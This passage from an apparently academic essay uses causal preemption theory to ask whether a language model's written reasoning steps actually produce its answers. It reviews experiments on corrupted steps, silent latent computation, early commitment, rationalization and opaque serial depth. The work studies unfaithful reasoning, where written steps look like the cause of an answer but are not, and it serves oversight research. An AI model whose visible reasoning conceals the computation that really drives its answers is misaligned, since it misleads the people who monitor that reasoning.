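| W (sound steps) | K (silent ability) | B | A, written route first | C | R | A, latent route first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two columns for A are identical. In both models, the answer is right whenever W or K is 1, so both reduce to A = W or K. The model of symmetric overdetermination starts with that equation.

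An experiment that only switches W and K and records A therefore cannot separate the three arrangements, however many questions it includes. The corruption test and a truncation test that removes all the steps both switch W from 1 to 0. Measuring question-only accuracy means recording A with W at 0, which reveals K. Choosing a harder problem or a weaker model can bring K down to 0. All three arrangements predict that, after the corruption, a capable model will still answer 29 on the pencil problem but will fail on a problem it cannot solve silently.

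Mueller recommends disabling a part where it is active and also activating it where it is normally inactive. Activating the written route would mean giving sound steps to a model that cannot solve the problem without them. If the model then answers correctly, the written route is sufficient by itself. That result fills in the second row of the table, but the dispute is about the first row, where both routes are available.

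The shared table is also a problem for a common definition of faithfulness. According to *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), faithful reasoning must be causally coupled to the answer, so that altering the reasoning changes the prediction. Written steps correctly fail this requirement if the latent route came first. But they also fail it if the written route came first and produced the original answer, and a silent backup produced the same answer after the steps were altered.

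These simplified equations treat missing and false steps alike, although a written 37 pulls the model toward 30 and missing steps do not. They also ignore how strongly the model favors 29. If both routes add to the score for 29, spoiling the steps will lower that score even if 29 remains the top answer. A perfect backup would restore the score in full, but an imperfect one would let it drop too, so a drop does not prove that both routes contributed.

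### What separates the arrangements

The simplest equation for the two rock throwers, BS = ST or BT, has the same fault. In *Causes and Explanations* (2005), Halpern and Pearl conclude from this example that to show one event rather than another was the cause, a model needs a variable whose value depends on which event was the cause. They compare this to evidence in court. If two people fired at the victim from different sides, the side on which the bullet entered shows whose shot was fatal.

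B and R serve this purpose for the written and latent routes. The three arrangements give the same answer in the undisturbed run, where W and K are both 1, but the steps leading to it differ.

| Arrangement | Does the written route supply the answer? | Does the latent route supply the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Written route first | Yes (W = 1) | No (B = 0) |
| Latent route first | No (R = 0) | Yes (C = 1) |
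| Symmetric overdetermination | Yes | Yes |

An experimenter has to compare the three arrangements in the undisturbed run, because corrupting the written steps makes the latent route supply the answer in all of them. If the model silently computes the 29 after the experimenter changes the 36 to 37, that is no evidence that it did so before the change.

Halpern and Pearl worry that a variable of this kind can assume the causal verdict it is meant to help reach. They consider letting BS have one value for "shattered by Suzy's rock" and another for "shattered by Billy's", and say this borders on cheating. B and R have the same problem, because "supplies the answer" is already a causal description. To be useful, they have to correspond to something a researcher can find in the activations without first deciding which route was the cause. One candidate is a state that represents 29 before the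 model has written anything. Another is a flow of information from the written 36 to the position where the model produces its answer.

Once B and R have values, the freezing test can identify the cause. In the model where the written route comes first, B is 0 in the actual run. If we hold B at 0 and change W to 0, A becomes 0. The answer depends on the written steps when the backup is held inactive, so they caused it. Changing K to 0 while W stays at 1 has no effect on A, so the silent ability did not cause the answer.

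The results reverse when the latent route comes first. Holding R at its actual value of 0 and changing K to 0 makes C and A 0 as well, so the silent computation was the cause. Changing W to 0 leaves C at 1 and the answer at 29. The answer would depend on the written steps if C were held at 0, but the test allows only actual values, and C is 1 in the actual run. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) rules out Billy's throw as a cause for the same reason.

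In symmetric overdetermination, neither route is a backup that can be held fixed. As with two rocks that hit at once, changing W alone or K alone does not change the answer. Definitions of causation differ on whether each route is a cause or only the two together are.

Freezing is routine in a neural network, though it was unrealistic for Suzy and Billy. A researcher can corrupt the written 36 and also overwrite the activations that would otherwise produce 29 silently, much as Gong and colleagues held the backup heads at their earlier outputs. The hard part is finding the right activations. If the researcher misses some, the model may still answer 29, and the written steps will wrongly appear to have played no part in the original answer. If the researcher overwrites too many, the model may lose the ability to use its text at all, and a wrong answer will not show whether the steps mattered.

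It is not obvious what to assume before someone has measured B and R. Dyrkolbotn proposes a principle of presumption, by which a possible cause counts as preempted only if independent evidence supports that conclusion. An unchanged answer is not such evidence, because it is expected under all three arrangements. By this principle, researchers should not call the written steps idle merely because the answer did not change in a corruption test, or the latent route idle merely because the model wrote sensible steps. But the principle only assigns the burden of proof, and gives no reason to believe that both routes contributed.

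### Early or late preemption

The equations identify the route that produced the answer, but not whether the preemption was early or late. The standard equation for Billy's rock, BH = BT and not SH, has the same form as the equation for the silent backup, B = K and not W, yet Billy's is the textbook case of late preemption. The distinction depends on whether the backup stopped before the effect occurred or was still under way at that moment, and neither equation represents time.

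When the written route reaches the answer first, the natural reading is early preemption. On that reading, the silent computation of 29 never begins, or it stops before the model has finished working from its text. The silent computation might instead be slow and still incomplete when the written steps produce the answer. That would be late preemption, with the silent route as the backup.

The case where the latent route comes first is harder because it depends on what we take the effect to be. The obvious choice is the emitted answer, the "29" that appears after the written steps. Lanham and colleagues point out that this order does not imply that the reasoning caused the answer. However, the order does mean that the appearance of the answer cannot be what stops the written route, because both routes have finished by then. The model has written all its steps, and the forward pass for the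 answer token has gone through every layer, since the software picks a token only when the pass is complete.

The emitted answer is therefore not a case of late preemption in the strict sense. If the silent result prevents the model from using its text, the written route ends before the answer appears. This is early preemption, with the written steps as the backup. If both the text and the silent result reach the final pass and the model bases its answer on the silent result, the case is more like trumping, as when soldiers hear a sergeant and a major both order them to advance, and advance because of the major's order.

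If a model answers first and explains afterwards, this could be late preemption of the written route even when the effect is the emitted answer. For example, the model might emit "29" and then write out a calculation that would have led to 29 if it had come earlier. But in the usual tests of written reasoning, the steps come before the answer.

The other possible effect is answer commitment, the point after which the model's internal state favors its final answer and no longer shifts. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (Kolter, Risteski and Raghunathan, 2026) describes models that commit to an answer early and use their remaining tokens to rationalize it. Suppose that a model commits to 29 as soon as it has read the pencil problem, then writes that 3 × 12 = 36 and that 36 − 7 = 29. Without the silent computation, those lines would have led it to the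 same commitment some tokens later. But the model commits before it writes them, so they cannot cause the commitment. This is late preemption, and the written steps correspond to Billy's rock.

Halpern and Pearl show how to include timing in the equations. In their version, a rock hits the bottle at a given moment only if someone has thrown it and the bottle is not already broken. The broken bottle, rather than Suzy's rock, then keeps Billy's rock from hitting anything. For the pencil problem, let S1 be 1 if the model has committed to 29 by the end of the question, and S2 be 1 if it has committed by the end of its written steps. R is now 1 if the steps bring about the commitment.

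- S1 = K
- R = W and not S1
- S2 = S1 or R
- A = S2

S1 has the role C had before, so these are the earlier equations for the latent route with times added. The second equation now shows that the commitment itself stops the written route.

The emitted answer still has the same cause. If R is held at 0 and K is changed to 0, the model never commits to 29 and never emits it. But the answer does not show when the model committed, since the model writes "29" at the same point in the text either way. Evidence about timing must therefore come from the commitment. Halpern and Pearl give a similar example, in which Joe cannot drink his favorite cocktail from the bottle on Tuesday night because Suzy has broken it. If she had not thrown her rock, Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, and Joe's evening would have been the same. Her throw still caused his disappointment, even though it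 did not hasten or alter it.

Choosing commitment as the effect has two drawbacks. A model's preference for 29 may grow gradually, so the moment of commitment depends on the cutoff the researcher chooses, as in Mueller's point about cutoffs. A low cutoff may place the commitment before the first written step and make the steps look preempted, while a high one may place it after the last step and make them look like the cause. The definition also describes only what happened in one particular run. A preference that did not shift while the model wrote correct steps might still have shifted if the steps had contradicted it.

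The model may also commit to an answer partway through the text. Suppose it commits to 29 after writing 36 but before writing the subtraction. The line "36 − 7 = 29" then came too late to produce the commitment, but the written 36 may have helped to produce it. Representing this case requires a separate variable for each line instead of a single variable for all the written steps.

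## Early preemption: the written steps are used and a silent backup is held off

A model that writes out the pencil problem and then answers 29 is a case of early preemption, with latent computation as the backup, if three conditions hold:

- The written steps produced the 29.
- The model could have reached 29 by latent computation alone.
- Latent computation did not supply the 29 in this run, and the reason is that the text was there.

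The reason in the third condition matters because latent computation might also stay idle for reasons unrelated to the text. In that case, spoiling the text would not activate it, just as a bystander would not shoot if the first assassin hesitated.

### Silent ability and silent activity

The usual evidence for a silent backup is the model's accuracy when it answers from the question alone. High accuracy shows that silent computation is enough to answer many of the questions. It doesn't show that this computation was active while the model wrote out its steps, because researchers measure question-only accuracy in a separate run with no written steps.

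The score is also an average over many questions. To claim that the model has a backup for the pencil problem, a researcher needs its results on that problem, preferably from several attempts, since one correct answer could be a guess.

Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, tested whether the open model Qwen2.5-7B could solve problems without written steps, and whether it also computed silently when it wrote them. Each problem defines one letter in terms of another, such as b = 2 + 3 and a = 1 + b, and asks for a. The model got 69% of them right with no written steps, so it often had a silent backup. Shalev Merin then let the model write its steps, which began by restating the equation for b, and replaced its activations at either of two places in the question with those from a different problem. In 40 pairs of problems, this never changed the value the model wrote for b.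 If the model had already worked out b at those places, it did not use the result when it wrote the step. The check was small, and Shalev Merin concludes that the method cannot show whether the model holds a value for b before it starts writing.

Even if 29 could be read from the activations in the pencil problem, it might be a by-product that the model never uses. In another experiment, the same model completed sentences about the capital of the country in which a given city lies, without writing the country's name. Shalev Merin could read the country from the activations at the last word of the prompt with 92 to 100% accuracy. Yet replacing all the activations there with those from a prompt about a city in another country, in any layer up to the twentieth, left the answer unchanged. Replacing them at the city's name switched the answer to the other country's capital in more than 80% of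 cases.

### Removing the answer line

Most evidence that the text produces the answer comes from experiments that change the text. Garcia (2026) found in *The Last Word Often Wins* that such experiments can lead researchers to mistake where the text gives the answer for where the model computes it.

Garcia gave models ready-made solutions to grade-school word problems from the GSM8K collection, each ending with a line such as "The answer is 24". Garcia corrupted one third of each solution at a time, for example by swapping plus and minus or raising numbers by one, and asked for the final answer. With intact solutions, Qwen 2.5-3B answered 97% of 100 problems correctly, compared with 6% when given only the question. Corrupting the first or middle third did not lower accuracy, but corrupting the last third cut it to 21%.

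Garcia then removed only the answer line. On 300 problems, corrupting the last third now lowered accuracy by only 0.040, about a nineteenth of the earlier drop. The last third had mattered mainly because it contained the answer. Results for the larger Qwen 2.5-7B are harder to interpret, because replacing the answer line with a neutral sentence lowered its accuracy from 61% to 27% even without corruption. On the 76 problems it solved in both formats, replacing the answer line shrank the effect of corrupting the last third from -0.974 to -0.105.

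Once the line was gone, no single third of the solution mattered much to the 3-billion-parameter model. The largest change was -0.063, for the middle third. Yet the whole solution raised accuracy from 6% to 96%, so the model must usually have reached the answer from the remaining text, perhaps by redoing the spoiled arithmetic. It could have solved almost none of the problems silently from the question, since its question-only accuracy was 6%. An unchanged answer is therefore not enough to show that the model solved a problem silently from the question, because the answer can also come from a backup that relies on other parts of the text.

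Garcia also varied the steps and the answer line independently. Qwen 2.5-3B gave the right answer 95% of the time when a correct answer line followed corrupted steps, but only 40% of the time when a wrong answer line followed correct steps. The steps can still affect the final answer when a model writes its own solution, because they can produce the answer line, which then produces the final answer, much as A's shot kills the dictator by way of the bullet.

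### A wrong answer after correct steps

Garcia's most direct test keeps every step correct and changes only the answer line. For the pencil problem, the solution would give 3 × 12 = 36 and 36 − 7 = 29, then "The answer is 31". The table shows how often each model gave the right answer and how often it followed the wrong line.

| Model (billions of parameters) | Right, question only | Right, correct line | Right, wrong line | Followed wrong line |
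|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (3) | 6% | 97% | 28% | 63% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8) | 8% | 33% | 0% | 47% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7) | 5% | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral (7) | 5% | 100% | 2% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (7) | 1% | 99% | 2% | 98% |
| Qwen3 (8) | 0% | 100% | 27% | 73% |
| Phi-4 (14) | 0% | 85% | 39% | 30% |
| Qwen3 (14) | 7.5% | 100% | 52% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 (14) | 27% | 100% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5 (32) | 30% | 96% | 94% | 1% |

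Apart from Phi-3-mini, models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong line 63 to 100% of the time, while the largest model, with 32 billion, almost never did. The decline is less steep than these extremes suggest. The 100% figure is for Qwen 2.5-7B, which often put a stray minus sign before its answer, and Garcia counted −260 as 260. A strict count lowers its rate to 30%, although it never gave the right answer on either count. Qwen 2.5-7B was also given a more forceful wrong ending in that test. On the plainer version used for the 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong line 59% of the time. Garcia tested no models above 32 billion parameters, so the results may not extend to the strongest systems of late 2026.

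The position of the wrong answer made a large difference. When Garcia moved it to a header before the question, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it only 2% of the time. Who wrote the steps made little difference, since Qwen 2.5-3B followed a wrong line 69% of the time after writing correct steps itself.

These results provide little evidence about the latent route, because the conflict is between two pieces of text. A model that answers 31 has followed the last line instead of the steps above it, and one that answers 29 may have copied it from the line before. Neither answer requires a silent solution, and eight of the ten models could solve at most 8% of the problems without text. For those eight, Garcia's evidence that the text produces the answer is strong, but there was almost no silent backup to hold off, so the answers depended on the text without preemption.

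Qwen 2.5-32B had a backup on 30 of the 100 problems, so it might have resisted the wrong line by solving those problems silently. Garcia therefore looked separately at the 70 problems it could not answer from the question alone, and it still got 93% of them right. The written steps almost certainly supplied those answers. By subtraction, it was right on 29 of the other 30, where either route could have produced the answer. Those problems are the most likely cases of early preemption in the experiment, but the results can't distinguish them from cases in which the latent route produced the answer.

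Before interpreting a corruption test, Garcia recommends checking that the model is clearly more accurate with the written steps than with the question alone. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the text, but it favors problems on which the model has no silent backup, and preemption can occur only when there is one.

Garcia tested whether models settle on an answer early by letting two Qwen 2.5 models write their own solutions to 200 problems, interrupting them after each step and asking for the answer. The 3-billion-parameter model was right 1.5% of the time before writing anything, 2% after one step, 14% after two and 56% at the end. It already answered correctly after the first step on 3.5% of the problems it eventually got right, compared with 4.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Garcia concludes that the models work toward the answer as they write.

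That fits the written steps producing the answer, but the figure of under 5% covers only the first step, on problems these models could rarely solve silently. It also measures the answer a model gives when interrupted, so it could miss a preference in the activations that does not yet determine the output. Other models and problems can give the opposite result. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a run in which a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model gave its final answer a probability of 97% from the first step.

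### Does the text hold the latent route off?

Another of Garcia's results bears on this question, although Garcia used it for a different purpose. The test used 60 artificial problems whose solutions state the necessary quantities at the start and do not restate the answer at the end. Phi-3-mini solved 80% of them when given an intact solution. It solved 14 (23%) silently, from the question alone, but only 2 (3%) when given a solution whose first third Garcia had corrupted.

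So on at least 12 problems, the text kept the model from giving a right answer it could give without text. Either the silent computation did not run, or it ran and the false text outweighed its result. Only the first would be early preemption. The sample is small, but the result also shows a limit of the equation B = K and not W, in which spoiling the steps is enough to activate the backup. Spoiled steps can still determine the answer, and then question-only accuracy overestimates how often the backup takes over.

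In a question-only run, the prompt's request for an immediate answer, rather than the missing text, may activate the silent computation. If so, deleting a step from a solution in progress might not activate it. Separating the two explanations would require comparing runs with the same instructions, with and without the text.

Researchers have also looked inside models to see whether several routes to an answer are active at once. *How to think step-by-step* (Dutta, Singh and colleagues, 2024) examined Llama-2 7B on puzzles about invented creatures, whose made-up names keep the model from relying on remembered facts. A puzzle might state that lempuses are tumpuses, that tumpuses are bright and that Max is a lempus, then ask whether Max is bright. The researchers divided the written solution into ten short substeps, such as completing "Max is a" with "tumpus". They identified the attention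 heads whose output favored the right word, then traced where those heads had picked it up.

For each substep, several heads, all in the upper half of the model, supplied the same word in parallel. Some paths led back to the question, some to the steps already written and some to worked examples in the prompt. Substeps that drew an inference relied on the written steps, while those that copied a statement relied more on the question.

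Later work often interprets this finding more strongly. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) and Jia and Mu both describe a model that works toward an answer directly from the question while also following the steps, with the two paths converging in later layers. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) takes these parallel paths as evidence that written reasoning omits computations that affect the answer, but warns that findings from a model like Llama-2 7B may not apply to larger models.

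But the answers that Dutta and colleagues traced were the next words of single substeps. A head that copies "tumpus" from the question while the model writes "Max is a tumpus" does not thereby compute whether Max is bright. At the level of single words, the finding looks more like overdetermination than preemption, since both sources contribute and neither is cut off. Even that is uncertain, because the researchers showed that both sources were active but did not test whether either would have been enough alone. They deliberately left all the parallel paths switched on, since disabling one can make others compensate. Question-only accuracy does establish sufficiency, but it does not show which sources are active when the model writes out its steps.

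In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) try to measure the two routes separately. They block attention from the answer to either the question or the written steps, and record how far the answer's probabilities shift. Blocking the steps should cause a larger shift in a model that relies on them more. They compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54%, so they expected a larger shift in Qwen3-8B. They found a smaller one and concluded that this measure is unreliable by itself. A silent backup that took over when the steps were blocked could produce this result, although the experiment did not test for one.

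Blocking the answer's attention to the question comes closer to freezing the latent route, but doesn't freeze it completely. The model has already attended to the question at every position in the written steps, so the activations there may hold results of silent computation as well as the content of the words. The answer can still draw on those activations.

### When a silent backup can still start

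The second assassin gives up the attempt as soon as A fires, so Lewis could use the bullet's flight as the intermediate event on which the death depends.

A language model has no corresponding moment after which the backup can no longer run. Every forward pass can read the question again, so a model that has written "3 × 12 = 36" without silently computing 29 may still compute it at any later token, up to the answer itself.

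Shalev Merin's results suggest that a silent solution can form late. When Qwen2.5-7B answered the letter problems directly, five tokens separated the equation for b from the start of the answer. Shalev Merin replaced the activations at all five, in every layer, with those from a problem with a different b but the same answer. If those tokens had carried b forward, the model should have produced a new, predictable answer. It did in at most 0.3% of pairs, compared with 88 to 90% when the replacement was at a digit in the question. A second version of the test, which could also detect a finished answer being passed to the output, had an effect in about 8% of pairs.

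The model mostly took the digits straight from the question while computing the answer token. The digits in the question stopped affecting the answer only after layer 23 of 28. On a problem this easy, the model needed almost no silent computation before the answer token. This result comes from one model on single-digit sums, and the model may have looked up a memorized result instead of calculating in two steps.

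If the pencil problem works the same way, the written 36 cannot be Lewis's intermediate event, because if it vanished just before the final pass, the model could still compute 29 from the question. The intermediate event must occur inside that pass, at a layer where the activations already hold the 29 obtained from the written steps and too few layers remain to compute it again from the question. This would still be early preemption, but only by a few layers, as if the second assassin had lowered his rifle only when A's bullet had almost reached its target.

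Nothing interrupts the final pass the way lowering a rifle prevents a shot. The backup is inactive only if the layers of that pass never compute 29 from the question. If they do compute it, the case is closer to trumping or overdetermination.

The freezing test still works, but freezing the activations at the end of the question is not enough, because the model can start computing the answer latently again after that. Let B<sub>t</sub> be 1 if latent computation supplies the answer during the pass for token t, and let the backup variable B be 1 if any B<sub>t</sub> is 1. To show that the answer depended on the written 36, a researcher must change the 36 and hold every later B<sub>t</sub> at 0, including the one for the answer token. Because the backup can start late, finding no trace of 29 before the first written step does not show that it stayed inactive throughout the run.

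### Problems that need many serial steps

A backup that can start at any time still has to finish within the model's depth. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do without passing through something a person can read, such as a written token. They count only elementary operations that must run in sequence, so a thousand additions done in parallel add no more depth than one.

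Google's open model Gemma 3 27B has a calculated upper limit of 11,322 + 20 log<sub>2</sub> T operations, where T is the number of tokens in the text. The limit is 11,522 with about 1,000 tokens and 11,662 with about 131,000. Making the text 128 times as long raises the limit by only about 1%, so a silent attempt that starts with the first written step can go hardly any deeper than one that starts at the answer. The limit describes what the architecture allows, and the model may be able to do far less in practice.

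If a problem needs more serial steps than this, the latent route cannot reach the answer from the question alone, no matter when it starts. One such problem is the rearrangement task that He and colleagues used. The small transformers had no backup on that task, so the right answer depended on the written steps.

A partial backup can still develop as the text grows. In another of Garcia's experiments, a model received the opening steps of a correct solution and had to answer immediately. Accuracy rose from 2% with no steps to 5% with one, 27% with two, 53% with three, 77% with four and 99% with the complete solution. Each written step left less for the model to compute silently, so near the end of a long solution, a model may be able to make up for a missing or damaged step even if it could not have solved the whole problem silently.

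This kind of backup works from the earlier written results, so the answer still depends on the text as a whole. It may explain why GPT-4, in Gao's experiment, often recovered from a changed number on problems it could not solve without writing. It should be measured by how often the model can answer from the question and the steps before the altered one without writing any more, not by question-only accuracy.

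The boundary between easy and long problems also moves as models improve, probably because they make better use of a similar depth. Ward and colleagues found that the tasks models can complete without writing have grown much longer, while *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026) finds that the depth of open-weight models mostly follows their number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. It also cites OpenAI's chief scientist, who puts the depth of the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

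Some proposed designs would remove the requirement that a silent computation fit into the layers of a single pass. What Sheffield and colleagues call a full-bandwidth transformer passes internal activations from one token to the next alongside the text. A silent computation could then continue through the entire written solution, and even a problem with a long series of dependent steps might have a silent backup.

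## Recovery from errors inserted into the written reasoning

An experimenter who changes the 36 in the pencil problem to 37 can get one of three results. In silent recovery, the model answers 29 without mentioning the error. In overt recovery, it points out the error, perhaps by writing "wait, 3 × 12 is 36", and then answers 29. In error propagation, it subtracts 7 from 37 and answers 30. Researchers have often taken either kind of recovery as a sign that the model was not relying on its written steps.

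### Recoveries with and without a visible repair

Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, questioned that interpretation. They argue that if a model points out the error and works out the right value in writing, its recovery is not evidence that the written reasoning is unfaithful. They therefore had people read the recoveries as well as counting them.

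They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B on four collections of arithmetic word problems. For each model and collection, they took 300 correct solutions, changed a number in each, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. They checked the errors by hand and kept only those that would lead to a wrong answer if the model followed them. Three trained students then sorted the recoveries.

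Yee and colleagues call a recovery faithful if the text gives a reader good grounds for the answer, which is not the causal sense of the word. Faithful recoveries include the overt ones and also some silent ones, in which the continuation redoes the calculation or states the right value directly after the error without comment. In unfaithful recoveries, the right answer appears with no repair that a reader could follow.

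In their first experiment, they raised a number by either 1 or 101, expecting the larger error to be easier to notice. The table shows the results for GSM8K's grade-school problems, as shares of all altered solutions.

| Model | Error | All recoveries | Visible repair | No visible repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +1 | 79% | 51% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | +101 | 98% | 81% | 17% |
| Claude 3 Opus | +1 | 68% | 3% | 65% |
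| Claude 3 Opus | +101 | 90% | 2% | 88% |
| Llama 3 70B | +1 | 32% | 3% | 29% |
| Llama 3 70B | +101 | 79% | 7% | 72% |

All three models recovered more often from the larger error. GPT-4 made more visible repairs and fewer invisible ones, while most of the additional recoveries in the other two models were invisible.

In the second experiment, Yee and colleagues gave the models a reason to expect mistakes by replacing ten letters or other non-numerical characters in the text before the error. This left the logic intact but made the text look careless. Claude 3 Opus then recovered on 99% of the GSM8K problems, up from 70%, almost always without a visible repair. GPT-4's visible repairs rose from 52% to 69%, and its invisible repairs fell by about half. When the researchers instead asked the models to watch for mistakes and fix them, Claude's visible repairs rose from 3% to 16%.

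The third experiment, on GPT-4 alone, varied how much evidence for the right value remained in the text. In the pencil problem, changing the 12 would be a copying error, because the model can still find the 12 in the question. Changing the 36 would be a calculation error, because it appears nowhere earlier. Changing the 36 in both "3 × 12 = 36" and "36 − 7" would be a propagated error. On GSM8K, GPT-4 recovered from 95% of copying errors, 79% of calculation errors and 26% of propagated errors. Visible repairs became rarer in that order on all four collections. Invisible repairs did not always become rarer. On the SVAMP collection, they fell from 30% to 21% and then rose to 41%.

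Yee and colleagues conclude from these differences that separate mechanisms produce the two kinds of recovery. The argument comes from neuropsychology, where two abilities that respond differently to the same damage probably rely on different mechanisms. The evidence for GPT-4 is weaker than it looks, because once a model recovers from 98% of errors, every additional visible repair must replace an invisible one. A large error may only prompt GPT-4 to write down a repair it would have made anyway. The results for Claude are harder to explain this way, because its invisible recoveries rose by about 30 points when the text looked careless, while its visible ones were rare throughout. Yee and colleagues also state that whatever made one kind more common made the other rarer, but larger errors made both more common in Llama 3.

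### Recovery and the difficulty of the task

Jia and Mu ran the corruption test on a much larger scale. Their main model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, answered questions from GSM8K, MMLU (a collection of exam questions) and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks). They kept 7,691 correct solutions and produced 21,238 altered continuations from them. In the GSM8K solutions they changed a number or an operator, for example replacing a plus with a minus. In the others they inserted false statements, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct or an argument ruling out the right one.

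They sorted the continuations into self-correction, error propagation and silent bypass, in which the model carries on as if the error were not there. Another language model did most of the sorting between silent bypass and self-correction.

| | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the change | 86.5% | 74.8% | 57.9% |
| Silent bypass | 94.5% | 41.5% | 37.4% |
| Self-correction | 1.6% | 36.3% | 21.7% |
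| Error propagation | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |

The split between bypass and self-correction depends heavily on the judge's instructions. Jia and Mu had the judge re-sort the 15,336 continuations that did not propagate the error under four sets of instructions, and the share it called silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Much of the disagreement is over continuations that use the right value without commenting on the wrong one. Under the instructions used for the table, the judge counted many of these as corrections. Two people who independently labeled 500 continuations mostly called them bypass, so the table probably overstates self-correction.

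The judge's instructions cannot change the propagation rate, because that category depends on whether the final answer is wrong. However, the human labels showed that the program that extracted the answers on BBH had marked some correct ones as wrong, often because it picked up a stray letter "A". In a small random sample, the annotators found propagation in 24% of BBH continuations, compared with 44% under the original labels. BBH still had the highest rate of the three collections, though by a smaller margin.

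Only the GSM8K errors were numerical, so the table doesn't show whether GSM8K differs because it is easy or because Gemma recovers easily from numerical errors. To test the two explanations separately, Jia and Mu added the missing combinations. The next table shows how often errors propagated on GSM8K and on a BBH task of longer arithmetic expressions.

| Type of error | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
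|---|---|---|
| Number or operator changed | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement in words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Errors of both types propagated more often on the harder task. In a regression on 28,584 continuations, Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and 0.8% to the type of error. This probably overstates difficulty's share. On multistep arithmetic, propagation differed by 46 percentage points between the two types of error, but the regression treats that task as its own difficulty level and includes only numerical errors there, so the whole rise in propagation is attributed to difficulty. However, merging the task with the rest of BBH lowers difficulty's share only to 97.1%, and other comparisons also support difficulty as the main factor. With the same format and the same kinds of false statement, propagation across MMLU subjects ranged from 7.5% in high-school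 psychology to 53.7% in "global facts".

The pattern also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model, where errors propagated in 12% of continuations on GSM8K and more than 60% on the other benchmarks. It was less regular in a 7B DeepSeek reasoning model, where errors propagated in 5% of cases on GSM8K, 3% on MMLU and 17% on BBH, although the model was more accurate on MMLU than on GSM8K.

Gemma's 3.9% on GSM8K is hard to reconcile with Yee and colleagues' result for the much larger Llama 3 70B, which failed to recover from an error of 1 on 68% of the same kind of problem. The choice of errors may explain part of the gap. In Jia and Mu's example, a girl buys 3 more apples in the question but 7 more in the solution. This is a copying error, the type GPT-4 recovered from most easily. A recovery rate therefore depends on how much correct information the experimenter left in place as well as on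 how the model works.

Jia and Mu also trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the outcome from Gemma's activations around the inserted error. The best probe for silent bypass was right 79% of the time, compared with 67% for always guessing bypass. They then tried to change the outcome by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the activations while the model writes. They chose the direction that best separated propagating continuations from the rest. Steering never made the answer wrong in 726 continuations of the bypass type, and about 94% of the propagating ones stayed wrong. Random vectors did no worse. Steering along eight directions at once corrected 14 of 57 propagating cases at the strongest setting. So the activations contain information about the outcome, but Jia and Mu found no simple way to control it. They point out that other kinds of intervention might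 succeed.

### Three accounts of a recovery

Suppose again that the model answers 29 after an experimenter changes the 36 to 37. This could have happened in at least three ways.

- Constant latent route: the model computed 29 silently in the original run and did the same after the change. The written steps were idle both times.
- Triggered latent route: in the original run, the model subtracted 7 from the written 36. It computed 29 silently only because the text had gone wrong.
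- Fresh written steps: after the change, the model worked out the answer again in the text that followed, for example by writing "36 − 7 = 29".

A constant latent route is unlikely to be the usual explanation for Gemma's recoveries on GSM8K. Jia and Mu attribute the 94.5% bypass rate to arithmetic shortcuts that let the model reach the answer without using the altered text. But in Garcia's experiments, none of the four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters could answer more than 5% of GSM8K problems from the question alone. If Gemma is even roughly similar, it had no complete silent solution to most of the problems on which it recovered, and must have used the steps before the error, the undamaged part of the altered step, or what it wrote next.

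The best evidence for a triggered route comes from *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers in writing. To add 111 and 435, for instance, the model writes "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546". The researchers changed the second 511 to 611 and checked whether the model then wrote 641, which follows from the error, or 541. Across 256 sums, it followed the error 21% of the time.

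Taken alone, this result suggests that the model mostly ignored the altered number. Kang and colleagues then ran a freezing test on the model's attention patterns, which determine how strongly each position in the text draws on each earlier one. They recorded these patterns in unaltered runs on 20 other sums and imposed them on the altered runs, so that the model had to gather information as it normally does. The model then followed the error 73% of the time. When they imposed patterns from other altered runs as a control, the rate was 15%, so imposing patterns does not by itself explain the increase.

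In ordinary runs, then, the model relied on the written number far more than the simple corruption test indicated, and corrupting the number made the model use another source. A second experiment is consistent with this. Changes to the activations in layers 5 to 19 mostly carried through to the next number, while changes before or after those layers mostly did not. Kang and colleagues suggest that the early layers detect the inconsistency and later ones avoid the faulty number. However, all their experiments used one simple task, and this step showed the effect more clearly than most other steps did. The model may also have used the text rather than a latent source, because the first, correct 511 was still there.

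*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often leave errors in their own text that they would correct in someone else's. Adding the word "Wait" reduced this blind spot by 89% on average without further training, so the models could already make the corrections but usually did not start them. This is indirect evidence that a backup can stay inactive until something triggers it.

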